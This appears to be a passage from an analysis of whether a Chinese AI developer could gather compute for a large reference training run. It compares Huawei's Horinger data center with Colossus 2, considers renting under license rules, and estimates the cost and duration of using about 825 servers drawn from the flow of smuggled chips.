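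Chinese-made chips could supply part of a run. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. If Colossus 2 has the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI forecast, Horinger has about 98,000, or 60 percent of what the reference run needs. The comparison uses rated speeds, which Huawei's chips may not reach in training.

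By contrast, an American developer using Colossus 2 would need only 12 percent of it for the run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A lot of computing power therefore belongs to companies that might rent it out, but a Chinese developer now needs a license to use much of it.

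Buying the servers for a run of 5e25 operations is more realistic. The 825 servers hold about 16,500 H100e, or 3 percent of the estimated flow of smuggled chips in 2025, so a buyer that year could probably have found them without raising the price much. In December 2026 they would cost about $2.5 billion, if enough were for sale. With only 825 servers, a developer would need 1,000 days to do the full reference run.
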